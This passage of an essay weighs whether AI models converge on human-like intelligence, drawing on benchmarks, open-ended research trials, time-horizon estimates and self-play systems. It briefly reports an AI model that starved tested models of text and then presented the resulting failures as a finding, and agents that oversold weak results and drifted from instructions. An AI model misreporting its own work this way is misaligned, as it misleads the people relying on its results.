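These correlations are weak evidence that a single mechanism produces all the scores. Among children aged 4 to 14, height, running speed and vocabulary are correlated because all three increase with age. Newer models usually come from better-funded training that covers more subjects, which would raise their scores everywhere even if each subject required a different mechanism. A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts that OpenAI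 model at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but higher for software, at 167.

A more serious limitation is that the index covers only tasks that someone has turned into a test, and many unfamiliar tasks are hard to score.

### Open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers are easy to check, and its performance on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society.

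In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and work on their own for long periods, the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra computing power for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the agents' two papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

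The agents' ideas were mostly reasonable, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. They finished with more than half the money unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the markers knew that an AI had written them. The models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are also no longer the best, but newer models have similar trouble. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own organisation's work and marked the results by the standards they use for employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing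 so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported the failures as a discovery about those models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that these two newer models, the leaders on Epoch's index, did not meet the employee standard either.

Other tests gave similar results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked nine leading agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers, in directions that scientists had chosen. None of the 135 submissions met all three of its conditions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, added tasks that need judgment to its own tests, which it published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),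 METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Most people could not write a publishable paper on AI in six days either, so failing at this doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. The kinds of mistakes it makes are more informative, because people don't need a doctorate to notice that an approach has failed or that plenty of time and money are left.

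### Is the gap growing?

The writer Benjamin Todd argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that models are improving quickly at nearly everything and are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. He thinks people confuse models being worse at something with models improving slowly at it. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

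Todd and Kapoor's group could both be right. METR's best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*, is how long a person takes to do software tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's original graph it doubled every four months. Suppose the time horizon for open-ended work follows the same curve two years later. Two years is six doublings, so when models can do verifiable tasks that take a person 64 hours, they can do open-ended tasks that take one hour. A year later the figures are 512 hours and 8 hours. The lag is still two years, but the gap in task length has grown from 63 hours to 504.

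These numbers are only illustrative, and even for software the horizon is hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, length hardly affects how hard a task is for a model. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Work inside companies may be harder for models than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Benchmark estimates of this length were 33 times the figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google.

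### The profile beside that of evolved minds

Evolution and machine learning reward different things, which could explain much of this pattern. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes years to confirm. Natural selection works without such a check, because an animal that keeps digging where there is no food goes hungry. Selection has therefore had hundreds of millions of years to improve the ability to give up on a bad plan. Nearly every task involves this ability, so the argument from shared subtasks implies that broad training should have produced it early, but Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that it is developing late.

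People also learn from much less data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times the 100 million words that a child might hear by the age of ten. This comparison overstates the child's efficiency, because the child also learns from sight and touch and starts with an evolved brain, while the model learns about far more subjects. Once trained, models can learn some new tasks from a few examples, so the greatest inefficiency is in the initial training.

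AI agents differ more clearly from humans in how they learn after training, because an agent's parameters usually stay fixed while it works. Kirgis and colleagues' agents gradually stopped following instructions about how to divide their time and how long the paper could be. They went through dozens of rounds of automated review without an acceptance. Better notes may help, but a human researcher would learn something from each rejection during the project.

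Physical skill is harder to compare. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but these evaluations were not designed to compare it with animals. Few people can design an electronic device and nearly everyone can pick up a dropped screw, but different tasks may be difficult for models.

Gradient descent has therefore produced general intelligence to a considerable degree, though the abilities are still very uneven. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

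### What models inherit from human text

The abilities of language models would be much better evidence of convergence if the models had not learned from people. In the basic exercise, which The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, a model receives a piece of text with the last word missing and has to predict it. Suppose the text is a worked sum:

17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408

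Learning how people multiply, including counting in tens and splitting a number into parts, helps a model predict each step of a multiplication. If the model later multiplies in this way, it hasn't discovered the method independently. Its concepts, its ways of arguing and much of its knowledge of what to try next also come from people. Karpathy thinks this dependence on human artifacts muddles the "first contact" he describes.

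An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence is lost when a model can copy human methods from text. Suppose an independently trained system has a 90% chance of using human methods if different searches converge on the same methods, and a 10% chance if they don't. Finding human methods in that system would multiply the odds of convergence by nine. Now suppose a language model has a 90% chance of copying human methods from text and otherwise has to find its own. It will end up with human methods 99% of the time if searches converge and 91% of the time if they don't, so finding them multiplies the odds by only about 1.09.

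In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents that had not seen two papers proposed research directions that closely mirrored those the papers' authors had taken. This might be because a good researcher of any kind would try those directions first, or because the agents and the authors had read the same literature.

Human children also learn from other people, and no one brought up alone would invent algebra. Byrnes considers a child's learning the proper comparison with training a model. Models' reliance on human text is therefore a weaker objection to the claim that gradient descent can acquire general abilities from a culture, as a brain can. But it remains a serious objection to the claim that gradient descent would have developed those abilities without a culture, because human culture had to begin with brains that had no one to copy.

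### Systems that learned without human examples

Self-play provides cleaner evidence, because a program that plays only against itself has no human games to imitate. AlphaZero, for example, rediscovered popular chess openings this way. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), DeepMind's paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, compares self-play with imitation more directly. DeepMind trained one network by self-play and another of the same design on human experts' games. The network trained on human games was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day.

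AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that human Go players use in the corners of the board, and later favored some that they had not known. It also learned in a different order from humans, picking up ladders, which beginners learn in their first lessons, surprisingly late.

People can learn from what these systems find. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero's network and used chess positions to teach them to four grandmasters, who got better at solving positions of the same kind. But self-taught systems can also have weaknesses that no good human player shares. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found that KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by self-play, often fails to detect that a large ring-shaped group of its stones is in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games without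 a computer's help. KataGo shares many strategies with human experts, but it evidently evaluates the safety of a group differently.

Machine searches have also rediscovered ways of learning. AutoML-Zero's evolutionary search, for instance, found small neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Evolutionary search thus produced the other kind of search in this comparison, though people had chosen the tasks and the operations it started from. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2025 that a search across many simulated environments had found a reinforcement learning rule that beat hand-designed ones on Atari games and also worked in environments the search had not used.

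All these results come from narrow tasks. Self-play needs exact rules and a clear winner, so it works best on tasks that are easy to verify, and the rules limit the range of good strategies. Modular addition, where networks converged without human explanations, is narrower still. These cases show that independent searches can find the same methods when the problem is restrictive enough, but not whether they would do so across the range of problems a person faces.

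### Results that no human had

Imitation alone cannot explain everything that language models do. Nobody had previously solved the black-hole problems or proved the famous mathematical results that AI systems reached in 2026, so no text contained the answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, even when they are unlike human work. A model that begins by imitating people can therefore go beyond them. AlphaGo, for example, started from human games and went on to play moves that surprised the best players.

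But a new result can still depend on earlier human work. Mathematicians had defined the terms in these problems, identified the problems as important and developed most of the techniques for solving them. Turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form depends even more on human work, since people had already found the proof. The discoveries show that models can combine and extend human ideas in ways no human had managed, but they are not evidence that the models would have come up with the ideas of numbers, proof or black holes by themselves.

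Every living mathematician also learned the definitions from other people, so learning them this way doesn't make the models' achievements any less intelligent. It only limits what those achievements show about convergence. The models may share human methods because they started from them, even when they produce proofs that go beyond human knowledge.

### Training a mind without human data

The two explanations make different predictions about a system that acquires broad abilities without any data made by people. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed building such a system with an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would automatically search for the architecture, the learning algorithm and the learning environments, which engineers now mostly design by hand. He was most uncertain about the environments, on which there had been little research. He argued that the general approach must be able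 to work because it has already worked once, in evolution, though with an unfathomable amount of computation.

A test of convergence along these lines could go as follows:

1. Start with random parameters, and use no human text, pictures, recorded games or ratings.
2. Let a program generate a very wide variety of worlds, with objects to use, hidden information and other agents to deal with.
3. Test the trained systems on kinds of problem that none of those worlds contained.
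4. Examine how they solve them, and check whether they have developed anything like counting, causal reasoning or language.
5. Repeat the whole experiment several times, with evolution strategies as well as gradient descent.

If the systems did well on the new problems and used recognisably human methods, that would be strong evidence that both abilities and mechanisms converge. If they did well by unfamiliar methods, only abilities would have converged, which would suggest that language models inherited their human methods from humans. Clune expects something like this second outcome, since he thinks different runs would presumably produce different kinds of intelligence, with their own alien cultures. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the worlds might have been too simple or the training too short.

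In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 automatically generated games in XLand, a simulated world, without examples of human play. The agents could then make a reasonable attempt at games they had not seen before, including hide-and-seek. A later version learned new tasks in a similar world about as quickly as people did. But engineers had chosen XLand's physics, objects and types of goal, and none of the agents developed anything like science.

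That problem would remain in a larger test. Someone has to write the program that generates the worlds, and if those worlds contain countable objects, arithmetic will be useful there. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the real world contains such objects too, and the convergence argument depends on the structure of the world. But designers would need to avoid building in the solutions, such as a ready-made language. Comparing methods would also be difficult. Clune points out that people would probably not understand how the resulting machine works internally, and a system that has never encountered human language can't answer questions about how it thinks.

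Developers could run a cheaper experiment by training a language model on text from which they had carefully removed one idea, such as negative numbers, and then rewarding it for solving problems in which that idea would help. If several models invented negative numbers, they would have rediscovered a human idea instead of learning it from human text. The rest of their concepts would still come from people, so the experiment could test convergence on only one idea at a time.
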